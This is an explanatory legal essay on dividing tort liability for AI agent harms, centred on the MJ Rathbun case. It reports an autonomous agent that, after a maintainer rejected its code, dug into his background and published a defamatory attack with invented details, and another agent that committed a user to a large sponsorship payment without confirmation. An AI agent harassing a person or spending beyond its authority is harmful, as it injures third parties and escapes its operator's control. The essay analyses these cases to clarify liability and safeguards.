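# Dividing liability for an AI agent's harm between its operator and its developer

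## The problem and the case that produced the test

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps. It splits the goal into smaller tasks, chooses tools such as a web browser or a payment form, reads the results and carries on, often with nobody watching. Unlike a chatbot that only drafts an email, an agent can also send it. If the email harms a stranger, a court may have to decide which person or firm is liable. The operator is the person or firm that set the agent running and chose its task, its access and its supervision. The developer is whoever built the underlying model, or built and supplied the finished agent. Dividing the loss between them is a matter for tort law, under which an injured person claims compensation from those who wrongfully caused the injury.

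U.S. law has not settled how to divide liability for an AI agent's harm between its operator and its developer. At the end of September, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over attacks by its agents, and that Anthropic had warned that nobody yet knew how the law would treat liability for autonomous AI. Scholars have meanwhile proposed answers, including a test in *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) that considers what the operator knew and did, and which safeguards the system lacked. Yao developed the test using a real incident from February 2026, in which an agent published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code.

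### The MJ Rathbun incident

Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. Anyone can propose a change to its code by opening a pull request on GitHub, the site that hosts the project, and volunteers decide whether to accept it. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that by early 2026 coding agents had brought a surge of poor proposals, and the project had adopted a policy that a human must vouch for any new code and be able to show that they understand the change. On 10 February, he closed a pull request from an account named crabby-rathbun, which signed itself MJ Rathbun. He cited the rule that contributions must come from people, according to The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026).

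Shambaugh also rejected the agent's code because the maintainers had set the task aside for beginners. He had spent longer writing up the task than the fix itself would have taken, so that newcomers could learn on something small but real. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile to be worth having, so they would have turned the code down anyway.

The next day the account published a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The post attributed the rejection to insecurity and fear of competition, accused Shambaugh of prejudice, and used his past contributions to portray him as a hypocrite. According to Shambaugh, it also presented invented details as fact. The agent had also searched the internet for personal information about him. It then linked to the post from the pull request with the comment "Your prejudice is hurting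 matplotlib", which the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. An apology followed, but the post stayed online and the agent continued submitting code to other projects.

It is hard to say how much damage this did. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to the attack without the surrounding discussion. He also worried that an employer's AI screening tool might later find the post and treat its claims as true. But he had recognised the account as an agent from the start and spent hours that same day writing a rebuttal. He later wrote that it had worked, "for now".

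The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, and Shambaugh published the operator's statement. The operator called the project "a kind of social experiment". The agent was assigned to act as an autonomous scientific coder, finding bugs in science-related open-source projects, fixing them and opening pull requests. To keep it going, the operator had it schedule commands to run at set times for almost everything, including checking for mentions of its account, finding new projects and replying to comments, so in effect it prompted itself. The operator also told it to set up a website and blog often about its work, so that the operator could read the blog instead of getting messages.

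The operator had little contact with the agent and describes sending it replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack and did not read it before it was posted. (One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say", but it appears in a list of denials and is evidently missing a "not".) By the operator's account, the only reply to the agent's report of negative reactions was "you should act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator's statement does not include a reason.

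A plain-English personality file called SOUL.md described the agent as "a scientific programming God" and instructed it to hold strong opinions, push back against anyone who tried to bully it, and champion free speech. The file's "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information, and its closing line invited the agent to rewrite the file as it went along.

The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator apologized only "if" the experiment had personally harmed Shambaugh. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*, the operator deleted the virtual machine and the server, so the agent's internal structure can't be recovered. Nobody has verified the operator's account. Some observers suspect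 that a person ordered or wrote the attack, though Shambaugh thinks it more likely that the agent acted without direction.

### Who might have to pay

The agent itself cannot usefully be a defendant, because it is not a legal person and owns nothing with which to pay damages. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, took a similar view in a ruling under the federal hacking statute, which the technology blogger Mike Masnick covered in August 2026. The court treated a person, rather than the agentic tool, as the one "accessing" a computer. That ruling does not settle tort claims, but they raise the same question of which person is responsible.

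In the Rathbun case, the operator was closest to the harm. The operator picked the task, opened the accounts, told the agent to blog, and could have stopped it at any time. But a claimant would have to identify the operator, whose statement was anonymous.

The next party is the framework maker, which supplies the software that turns a language model into an agent with tools, memory and permissions. The framework here was OpenClaw, created by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes it as a program that runs on the user's own machine, connects to messaging services such as WhatsApp and Slack, and can read email, manage calendars and execute commands. It spread within weeks of its release in early 2026. People use it to book flights and clear their inboxes, and Scientific American's *OpenClaw* reports that when the agent cannot do something,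 the solution is often to give it access to better tools. The framework maker decides what every copy of the software permits by default, and the default SOUL.md already encouraged agents to have opinions and to evolve their own personalities. But as Shambaugh points out, no central party can switch off the copies once they are on hundreds of thousands of personal computers.

The model developers are the companies or projects whose language models produced the agent's words. The operator switched between several models from several providers, so no one company could see everything the agent was doing. To blame any one of them, a claimant would need records of which model was running when the attack was written. Other agents raise the same problem. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) observe that a "single" agent is often an ensemble of instances running on multiple models, and they argue that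 the law must identify which AI caused a harm before it can hold anyone accountable.

Shambaugh is the injured third party. He never installed OpenClaw, chose its settings or accepted any terms of service, so no contract determines what he may claim or from whom. That makes this a clear case for tort law rather than contract law. Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud* anticipated it with a hypothetical household agent that overhears its owner complaining about a coworker, logs on to Twitter and posts damaging lies about the coworker. The coworker seeks damages from the owner, who in turn seeks them from the manufacturer. The owner's claim is harder with OpenClaw because the "manufacturer" is both a free software project and several model companies.

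### Yao's test and its status

Yao begins the paper by objecting that public and legal debate over such cases tends to offer only two answers. Either the human who gave the instruction is fully responsible because the AI is a tool, or the company that built the system is strictly responsible because the AI's output is a product. Neither answer suits a harm that the user did not fully choose and the developer did not specifically foresee. Tort law has long had ways to divide responsibility among several parties, but in Yao's view it lacks a method for analyzing the interaction between human and agent that would let courts apply them.

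The paper applies its method to four incidents, the last of which is the Rathbun case. Yao argues that the operator's responsibility for the harm in that case depends on "how much autonomy they knowingly granted" and whether they disregarded warning signs. But a developer or deployer "may still bear primary liability" if the system enabled an agent to publish reputationally harmful content on its own "without granular permissions, review gates, or runtime grounding".

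Those two sentences from a long paper leave a good deal open. The first half describes a matter of degree but gives no threshold. It also depends on the word "knowingly", so an operator who never realised that the default settings allowed unreviewed publication has knowingly granted less than one who typed "you respond, dont ask me". In the second half, "may" does not establish a rule, and "primary" could mean either the largest share of the loss or the duty to pay first. The word "or" also leaves it unclear whether a developer is exposed to liability when any one of the safeguards is missing or only when all of them are.

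"Deployer" is harder to interpret than any of these terms. Many laws use it for the person this account calls the operator. Yao's sentence pairs it with "developer" and separates it from "operator", so it most naturally means a business that puts a finished agent into service for others to use. The Rathbun case involved no such business, only an individual who set up free software. The second half of the test must therefore apply to the framework maker or the model developers, or else to the operator again, this time as "deployer".

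The wording also covers only publication, but Yao reaches a similar result for a different kind of harm, which suggests that the pattern is general. In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He told the organisers he could not pay, they threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. On Yao's analysis, the developer, tool provider or deployer may be liable if the system had no spending caps, limits on authority or confirmation steps, and a user who knowingly gave the agent blanket power to make payments may have to bear part of the loss.

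Yao's proposal is an argument about how courts should allocate liability, and Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested it against what courts actually decide. The facts of the Rathbun case come from Shambaugh's blog and the operator's unsworn statement, so Yao hedges them. Yao also discusses a competing view from the legal scholar David Vladeck, who argued in 2014 that strict liability may be the only stable way to allocate losses from advanced AI. That would make most of the inquiry into the operator's state of mind unnecessary. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, by the lawyers Lee, Ryan and colleagues (July 2026), describes a separate framework from Stanford called "Phantom Agent", which addresses whether a developer, deployer or user can escape responsibility by pointing to the system's autonomy.

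### Permission scopes, review gates and grounding

The second half of the test relies on three technical controls. One of them, a permission scope (Yao's "granular permissions"), limits which actions, data, accounts or sums an agent can reach. Suppose a family lets an agent do the weekly grocery shopping with a prepaid card that has $150 on it. The agent may buy the wrong things, but it cannot spend more than $150. ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) mentions an experimental OpenAI agent that reportedly misspent a user's money without authorization, and warns that the same failure might have let through much larger sums. The Rathbun operator did use one kind of limit, running the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts to keep the operator's personal data from leaking. A scope that also protected other people would have let the agent open pull requests without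 giving it the means to publish a blog.

A review gate is a point at which the agent must stop until a human approves a described action. For example, if a tenant asks an agent to complain to the landlord about a broken boiler, the agent shows the tenant the letter and sends it only if the tenant approves. The description matters as much as the stop, because a button marked "continue" would not show the tenant that the letter threatens a lawsuit. In Heyneman's case, a gate would have held the sponsorship deal until he woke up. In Shambaugh's case, it would have shown the operator the text of the attack before anyone else could read it, although an operator who habitually answered "you respond, dont ask me" might well have approved it unread.

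Grounding is a check, while an agent runs, that its actions still match the user's stated goal and that its factual claims rest on sources. For example, a user asks an agent to book a family trip in the school holidays. After an hour of comparing fares, the agent has moved on to cheaper flights in term time, through steps that each looked sensible at the time. A grounding check compares the booking with the original request, finds that the dates do not fit and stops the purchase. The same check on the Rathbun agent would have compared its essay on a maintainer's character with its task of finding and fixing bugs, and looked for a source for each claim about him.

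The three controls fail in different ways. A spending limit works without anyone watching. A gate depends on someone reading what is on the screen, and Yao concedes that users may get used to clicking through. Grounding is the hardest to rely on because it usually depends on software to judge what other software is doing. Yao's design standard requires checks only in proportion to the risk.

### The legal ideas behind the test

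The wrong that Shambaugh describes is closest to defamation, which means communicating to others a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. Opinion generally does not count, so a court would have to separate the invented details in the post from its speculation about Shambaugh's motives. If some of the post were defamatory, the court would still have to decide who is liable for it.

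To prove negligence, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and thereby caused a foreseeable kind of loss. The usual example is a shopkeeper who mops the floor without putting out a warning sign. Foreseeability is the hard part with agents, because nobody could have predicted this particular post about this particular man. Some scholars reply that courts should ask only whether failures of that general type were foreseeable. Yao accepts that this helps to establish a duty of care, but finds that it does not help to divide the blame when several parties could have foreseen the same general danger.

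Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong because of the relationship between them, even if the party paying was not at fault. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist on the usual round, the employer is liable even if it hired and trained the driver with care. The rule covers only wrongs within the scope of the job, and it does not normally extend to independent contractors, who choose their own methods. A software agent is neither an employee nor a contractor, and the law does not treat it as capable of committing a wrong, so anyone who wants to apply these rules to software agents, as Yao does, has to argue by analogy.

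Product liability falls on those who make or sell a defective product. It is often "strict", meaning that the claimant must prove the defect but not carelessness. The defect may lie in how a particular item was built, in the warnings, or in the design of the whole line. A design defect is a flaw that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided, such as the lack of a blade guard on a saw when adding one would have cost a few dollars. The second half of Yao's test resembles this rule, with gates and scopes in place of the guard. Product liability fits a case like Shambaugh's imperfectly, because American courts disagree about when software counts as a product, and because the doctrine is aimed at commercial sellers, not people who give their work away, and developed around physical injury and property damage, not harm to reputation.

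Comparative fault divides responsibility for one loss among several parties by percentage. Suppose a jury values an injury at $100,000 and finds the operator 60% responsible, the framework maker 30% and a model developer 10%. In the simplest version, they owe $60,000, $30,000 and $10,000, and if the claimant was also careless, the claimant's own percentage is subtracted from the award. States differ on what happens when a defendant cannot pay or, like the Rathbun operator, has not been identified. Yao's test lists the facts that should raise or lower a share but attaches no numbers to them, so two juries could reach quite different splits in a case where the operator knew a great deal and the framework had no gates.

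## Establishing what the agent did and who chose it

Somebody has to establish what happened before a judge can weigh an operator's conduct against a developer's design. Yao relies on the interaction log, a timestamped record of the user's instructions, the agent's outputs, its tool calls, its intermediate reasoning and changes in the system's state. A tool call is a model's request to do something outside itself, such as running a command or publishing a page. A complete log would let a court find the point where the agent departed from the task its operator had set. Nobody has produced one for the Rathbun agent, and Yao expects the record in that case to be pieced together from configuration files, scheduled tasks, GitHub comments, blog drafts, operator prompts and platform logs.

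### What to secure first

The inquiry starts with the agent's instructions, because a court will measure every later step against them. Courts already treat prompts as evidence in other settings. Twigger (2026), in *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures*, reports on an expert witness whose team had used AI prompts to choose documents for her. A district judge held that the other side was entitled to the prompts because they were part of the basis for her opinions, but nobody had kept a complete record of them.

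The edit history of a configuration file matters as much as its text. Shambaugh points out that both the person who sets up an OpenClaw agent and the agent itself can rewrite its personality file, SOUL.md, while the agent runs. A copy taken after the harm may therefore differ from the version in force at the time, and it won't show who wrote which line. Shambaugh publicly asked for the file's history. The operator supplied the text but could not say when two of its more combative lines were added.

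Some records of what an agent did are kept only briefly. *Microsoft spotlights agent identity preview in a week of government scrutiny* (Robinson, 2026) describes a Microsoft feature that gives agents on employees' computers their own identities, so that a company can see which agent requested access and not just whose computer it was on. The sign-in and audit logs expire after 7 to 30 days unless the company sends them somewhere else, so a claimant who takes two months to find a lawyer may be too late to get them. Some companies also choose zero data retention, which means the model provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing, with exceptions that vary by provider (Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*).

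| Evidence | Usual holder | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and messages between operator and agent | Operator, messaging service, model provider | Until someone deletes them; under zero data retention the provider normally has no copy |
| Configuration and personality files | Operator | The current text lasts as long as the disk; older versions survive only if something saved them |
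| Permission settings and approvals | Operator, or the supplier of a hosted agent | A new setting may overwrite the old one |
| Tool calls | Operator's machine, and the outside service that received the call | The local copy lasts as long as the disk; the service follows its own schedule |
| Model versions and switches between models | Operator, and each provider for its own part | Varies by provider |
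| Sign-in and audit logs | Operator's company or its identity provider | 7 to 30 days in Microsoft's preview, unless exported |
| Alerts and complaints | Operator, and whoever sent them | The sender's copy may outlive the operator's |
| Published output | Hosting platform | Until the account holder or the platform removes it |

### Four questions about the harmful step

Yao wants courts to classify the particular step that did the harm, and not the incident as a whole, by putting four questions to the log:

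1. Did a human set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of stated subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as means to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the step cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? Yao counts a step as high-risk if it is irreversible, affects third parties, has legal consequences or reaches outside the user's ordinary environment.

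The second question largely determines how an act is classified. Suppose a traveller tells an agent to get a refund from an airline, and the agent threatens to publish a clerk's home address. The threat is a means to the refund, though a terrible one. If the agent gets the refund and then starts a campaign to have the clerk fired, the campaign is not a means to anything the traveller wanted. Yao places these two acts under different parts of the law of principal and agent. The fourth question determines only whether the agent should have stopped to ask.

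In the Rathbun case, a human probably gave the agent a goal, as the operator says they assigned it coding and blogging. But the operator is the main source for this, and Shambaugh warns that the operator's statement and the SOUL.md text published with it may be invented.

The record does not establish the chain of means. On one reading, the agent publicly shamed the maintainer who had refused its code as a crude way of getting the code accepted, which was its job. The agent's link to the post from the pull request fits this reading. So does the operator's instruction that the blog should cover the agent's dealings with people on GitHub, since a rejection is one of them. On another reading, the agent had stopped trying to fix software and was pursuing a new aim of its own, a quarrel with Shambaugh. Yao takes a position between the two, treating the writing of the attack as a move towards a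 substituted goal and its publication as an unauthorised means that the operator never confirmed. To choose between these readings, a court would need whatever subgoals the agent recorded between the rejection and the first draft. If the agent recorded any, they were probably on the machine that the operator deleted.

The agent's technical permissions are easier to establish. The agent had a GitHub account and a website, the operator had told it to use both, and everything it did there went through GitHub's ordinary command-line tool. Its declared scope is less clear, because SOUL.md contained one real rule, followed by the statement that everything else was "fair game". A court would need the file and the settings as they stood on 11 February, because GitHub's public record covers what the account did but not what the operator had allowed.

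The agent appears to have published the post without the confirmation it needed. The post affected a third party and carried legal risk, and the operator admits not having read it beforehand. But proving that nobody approved an action usually requires a log that shows no approval, and there is no log here. A private message telling the agent to go ahead would reverse the conclusion and leave no trace on GitHub.

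### Reasoning from a partial record

Shambaugh still estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered it or expected it and approved, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. These are personal judgements. He lists the evidence for each possibility but does not say how much weight he gave each item.

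The best hard evidence is a chart of the account's activity, which Shambaugh and a correspondent, Robert Lehmann, extracted from GitHub data. It shows the account working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, with the attack appearing eight hours in. This pattern and the speed with which the account researched and wrote its long posts are both strong evidence against a human typing everything. The estimated chance that a human did so is 5%, rather than lower, because nobody had seen an attack like this before, and because an early study from Tsinghua University estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

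The chart is much less useful for separating the other two possibilities. An agent that somebody had ordered to attack would also have run for 59 hours, so the chart is about equally likely under either possibility and should leave the ratio of 75 to 20 roughly unchanged. Shambaugh seems to accept this. In an interview in the Casualty Actuarial Society's *the stem hero at the front lines of the ai revolution*, he said that someone could have steered the agent part of the time, though clearly not throughout, and that the attack took only an hour or two.

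Whether the agent acted on its own has to be judged from softer evidence. In favor of autonomy, Shambaugh lists the agent's comments that corrective guidance came only afterwards, its apology, the absence of further attacks, and the fact that the post stayed up after the apology, which suggests no one was supervising the agent. The operator's statement also differs in style from the agent's posts, with spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes where the agent used straight ones. Against autonomy, the operator is anonymous, waited six days to come forward, gave a half-hearted apology, and could have messaged the agent at any time. Somebody also launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story going viral, which would supply a motive if the operator was responsible, but Shambaugh suspects opportunists. Much of the evidence for autonomy comes from the operator or the agent, so a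 judge might reasonably consider autonomy less likely than Shambaugh does.

In a civil case the claimant normally has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, so a jury that shared these odds would find that the operator had not ordered the attack. It would still have to decide how the agent became so combative. Shambaugh's 75% covers both the possibility that the operator wrote the file that way and the possibility that the agent gradually made it so through its own edits, and he gives no separate odds for each. Some lines in the file, such as "Your a scientific programming God!", look human, while others look like a model wrote them. The file told the agent to notify the user whenever it changed the text. If the agent did so, the operator received a message about each change, and those messages would be some of the most valuable evidence in the case.

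### The agent's own explanation as evidence

In a GitHub comment that Shambaugh quotes, the agent also argued that its operator bore less responsibility because the advice not to waste time arguing came after the incident. The same comment named the agent's own account as the one that had deployed it and given it the advice. Shambaugh thinks the comment is confused and gives it little weight, and a court should probably do the same. According to SOUL.md, the agent began each session with only its files for memory, so an explanation written days later could rest on little more than what those files contained.

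Reasoning that the agent recorded before the act is better evidence, because there was no harm yet to explain away. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log this reasoning, including the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. But the written reasoning is itself generated by the model and may not match the process that led to the action. This is a problem for Yao's second question, which concerns declared subgoals. Records of tool calls are more reliable, because the outside service that received the calls often has its own copy.

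*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts rely less on an agent's explanations and instead use how it observably operates as a proxy for human fault. The agent's pursuit of goals stands in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety architecture for the standard of care. The court then maps these onto a causal graph of developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users. The Rathbun agent's campaign against Shambaugh was clearly goal-directed, but to connect it to a human choice, the court would still have to rely on SOUL.md, whose history is missing.

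### When records are missing or a defendant controls them

A claimant who knows where records are can ask for a preservation order, which forbids the holder to delete them. Getting one can be slow, as the copyright suits by the *New York Times* and other publishers against OpenAI show. Wang's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order* (2025) recounts that the publishers raised OpenAI's deletion of ChatGPT output logs in January 2025, and that the magistrate judge at first refused to order wholesale preservation. OpenAI had objected, according to Law360's *OpenAI: ChatGPT Output Preservation 'Unprecedented' Privacy Violation*, that the publishers wanted everything regardless of relevance. In May Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete. That was four months after the publishers first raised the issue, several times as long as the Microsoft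 logs described above are kept.

Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) notes that the parties agreed to end the continuing duty under the order as of 26 September 2025. That November, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymized logs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that OpenAI had not explained how this would endanger users' privacy when a protective order already covered the material.

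A court can penalise a party that has lost evidence. In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic records. It applies when a party should have kept the records because a lawsuit was under way or expected, did not take reasonable steps to keep them, and they cannot be replaced. The judge may then order measures to repair the damage to the other side's case. The judge may also let jurors presume that the records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, known as an adverse inference, but only if the judge finds that the party intended to deprive its opponent of them. State courts have their own rules.

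The Rathbun operator might escape an adverse inference under that rule because Shambaugh had asked for the agent to be shut down, and deleting the machine is one way to do that. A lawyer would have asked the operator to stop the agent but keep the disk. Shambaugh did ask GitHub not to delete the account, so that a public record would survive.

Yao would be stricter. Where logs are missing, selective or self-serving, Yao thinks a court may draw an adverse inference against whoever controlled the logging, or shift the burden of proof to them, and does not require intent. Shifting the burden has some precedent. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned unseen in a motel pool that had no lifeguard and no sign warning of this, though the law required one or the other. The California Supreme Court made the motel prove that its failure had not caused the deaths, partly because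 a lifeguard would have been a witness.

Large developers may face this problem too. In July 2026 the publishers asked for sanctions against OpenAI, and a lawyer for the *Daily News* accused it of "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). The evidence allegedly destroyed includes ChatGPT conversation logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. These allegations were made in a motion and are not findings.

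### Is poor logging a design defect?

Yao also argues that inadequate logging is evidence of a defective design, but this argument has a problem with causation. A lifeguard might have saved the swimmers as well as seen them drown, but a perfect log of the Rathbun agent would not by itself have stopped the post. Logging prevents harm only when a person or system acts on the logs, as with the monitoring and alerts that the *Singapore Consensus* recommends to deployers. Without that, Yao's idea works better as a rule about who is liable when the facts are uncertain than as a theory of what was wrong with the product.

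Privacy is a serious objection to keeping everything. An agent that manages someone's email will log the private affairs of people who never agreed to it, and a company may choose zero data retention to protect them. On 3 December, the Department of Justice (2026) issued guidance for judging corporate compliance programmes. Under it, Robinson reports, prosecutors should consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people and AI systems did, whether zero data retention was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence. Smalley (2026) notes in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the guidance requires no particular way of keeping records. It does not govern tort claims, but its approach would suit them. A company that deletes the content of messages could still keep a record of the times, tools and approvals.

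The burden of keeping records is a weaker excuse for not having them. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditable Agents* that checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record of it added a median of only 8.3 milliseconds, though that figure leaves out storage and the staff to review the records. They also counted 617 security findings across six prominent open-source projects, which suggests that many agents lack even the basic security that trustworthy logs depend on. A developer could cite those findings as proof that poor logging is normal, but a claimant could reply that a practice can be careless even if the whole industry follows it.

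Software that runs on the user's own machine is the hardest case for Yao. OpenClaw's maker decides what the program records, but the operator owns the disk and can wipe it. It would be unfair to presume the worst against the maker because a stranger erased a server. At most, a claimant could argue that the program should have kept old versions of SOUL.md by default or stored evidence of its actions elsewhere. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes a tamper-evident audit trail anchored to a blockchain. Such anchoring generally means publishing a short digital fingerprint of the log, which can expose later changes but cannot restore a deleted log.

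### Unknown operators and several model providers

None of this helps a claimant who cannot name the operator. In the United States, a claimant can often sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court for subpoenas to companies that may know the person's identity. For Shambaugh, these would include GitHub, any company that hosted the server, and the model providers that billed for usage. Because the First Amendment protects anonymous speech, many courts follow *Dendrite v. Doe*, a 2001 New Jersey decision, and first require notice to the anonymous person and some evidence that the claim is sound. An operator who denies writing the post would find it awkward to claim First Amendment protection for it.

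Someone may also falsely claim to be the agent's operator. Shambaugh therefore asked anyone making that claim to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This is a sensible test of who controls an account today, but it does not establish who controlled it on the day of the attack or whether the rest of that person's story is true.

Ordinary logs attribute an action to an account, on the assumption that a person is behind it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* describes a workshop whose participants thought agents were breaking that assumption. Microsoft's agent identities partly solve this inside a company, which already knows its employees. They would not cover a hobbyist with a new GitHub account. Shambaugh wants rules that make agents traceable to their owners and require platforms to enforce this.

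Switching between model providers creates a separate gap in the record. GitHub shows when the post was published, so a claimant could ask each provider for requests from the operator's account in the hours before. If one company's model drafted the post and another's published it, each company would have records of only its own step. For systems of several agents, the *Singapore Consensus* makes whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for keeping the trail coherent. The nearest equivalent here was OpenClaw, which ran on the operator's virtual machine.

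If the providers' records are gone too, a claimant may be unable to prove whose model wrote the attack. Courts have sometimes helped claimants in that position. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had both fired carelessly towards the claimant and nobody could tell whose shot had hit him, so the California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that it was not his. A claimant seeking the same help against several model providers would first have to show that each of them had been careless.

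## Applying the law of principal and agent

Once the evidence is in, the judge needs a rule that attributes the software's act to someone who can pay for the harm. Agency law is an obvious candidate because it covers situations in which one person, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. It also includes centuries of cases about agents who exceeded their authority.

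Agency law is difficult to apply to AI agents because, under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them" (section 1.04, comment e). The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, published this summary of American case law in 2006. If a program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the user is in the same legal position as the user of any other faulty tool. Courts need not follow a Restatement, but it is a good indication of what they consider, as Gabison and Xian (2025) note in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*.

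The comment follows from the definition of agency, which requires two persons who both agree to the relationship. The words "at present" allow for change, but Mukherjee and Chang cite statutes in Idaho and Utah that expressly deny legal personhood to AI.

Treating the software as an instrument does not make its user liable for everything it does. A pedestrian hit by a cyclist whose brakes snapped without warning has to show that the cyclist was careless or that the brakes were defective. Someone harmed by an AI agent is in much the same position.

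Agency law applies in full to the people and firms involved with an AI agent, but only by analogy to the AI agent itself. If a clerk at a property company carelessly lets an AI agent email the tenants, the company is liable for the clerk's carelessness, just as it would be if the clerk had written the emails.

### Authority and ratification

A human agent has actual authority to do whatever the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, judging by the principal's words and conduct. That includes steps incidental to the goal. The principal is liable for any tort the agent commits while acting with actual authority.

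It can be hard to say which steps are incidental. Yao concedes that the ordinary language of authority can support either answer in the case of Sebastian Heyneman's Davos sponsorship, because a user may authorise broad outreach while wanting only a speaking slot or a meeting. Yao thinks the court should ask whether the payment was ever part of a plan that Heyneman shared, or only a method that the software chose and never showed him.

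Apparent authority protects outsiders who cannot see the principal's private instructions. It exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone speaks for the principal, and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. An operator who lets software write from the operator's own email account may create that belief. The doctrine applies mainly to the question of who is bound by a contract, but it also covers torts such as misrepresentation and defamation, where the appearance of authority can contribute to the harm. It is of little use against the Rathbun operator, because nobody reading the post thought MJ Rathbun spoke for a particular person.

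A business can also be liable for its software's statements without any finding that the software had authority to speak for it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

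Under the doctrine of ratification, if a principal later approves something an agent did without authority, the law treats it as authorised from the start. Conduct can amount to approval, but the principal must know the material facts, and the agent must have acted, or claimed to act, on the principal's behalf. A claimant could argue that the Rathbun operator approved the post by leaving the agent running afterwards, though the operator's comment, "you should act more professional", reads more like a mild rebuke than approval.

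Shambaugh might have a stronger claim under a rule of defamation law that doesn't require an agent. A person who knows that defamatory material is displayed on property they control, and unreasonably leaves it there, can be liable as if they had published it. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a California appeals court applied the idea to a tavern whose bartender had heard about a libel on the men's room wall and had not promptly removed it. The operator of a blog written by an AI agent is in a similar position once they have read a defamatory post on it.

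### Employees who wander off

An English judge drew the classic line around the scope of employment in *Joel v. Morison* (1834). A master is liable when his servant makes a detour while on the master's business, but not when the servant is "on a frolic of his own". A van driver who leaves the route to buy coffee is on a detour, but if he takes the van to the coast for the weekend, he is on a frolic, and anyone he hits can sue only him. Under the modern Restatement, an employee's act falls outside the scope of employment when it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

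Some courts give less weight to the employee's purpose. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his Coast Guard ship at night turned wheels on the dry dock's wall that let water in, and the ship slid off its blocks and damaged the dock. Although the sailor was not serving any purpose of the Coast Guard, Judge Henry Friendly held the government liable because damage by sailors coming and going was a characteristic risk of keeping a crewed ship there.

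A test of purpose is awkward to apply to software, which may have no intentions in the legal sense. Under the *Bushey* approach, a court could instead treat an AI agent's drift from its task as a characteristic risk of running it unattended for weeks, and the operator would remain liable.

### Contractors who choose their own methods

A homeowner who hires a roofing firm is not normally liable when a roofer drops a slate on the neighbour, because the firm is an independent contractor. Courts distinguish contractors from employees mainly by whether the hirer had the right to control the manner and means of the work. They also consider who supplied the tools and the workplace, how long the relationship lasted, and whether the worker had a separate business.

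The contractor rule has so many exceptions that in 1937 the Minnesota Supreme Court called it important mainly as "a preamble to the catalog of its exceptions". Hirers can be liable for harm from unusually dangerous work, for breaches of duties that the law does not let them delegate, and for their own carelessness in choosing or supervising the contractor.

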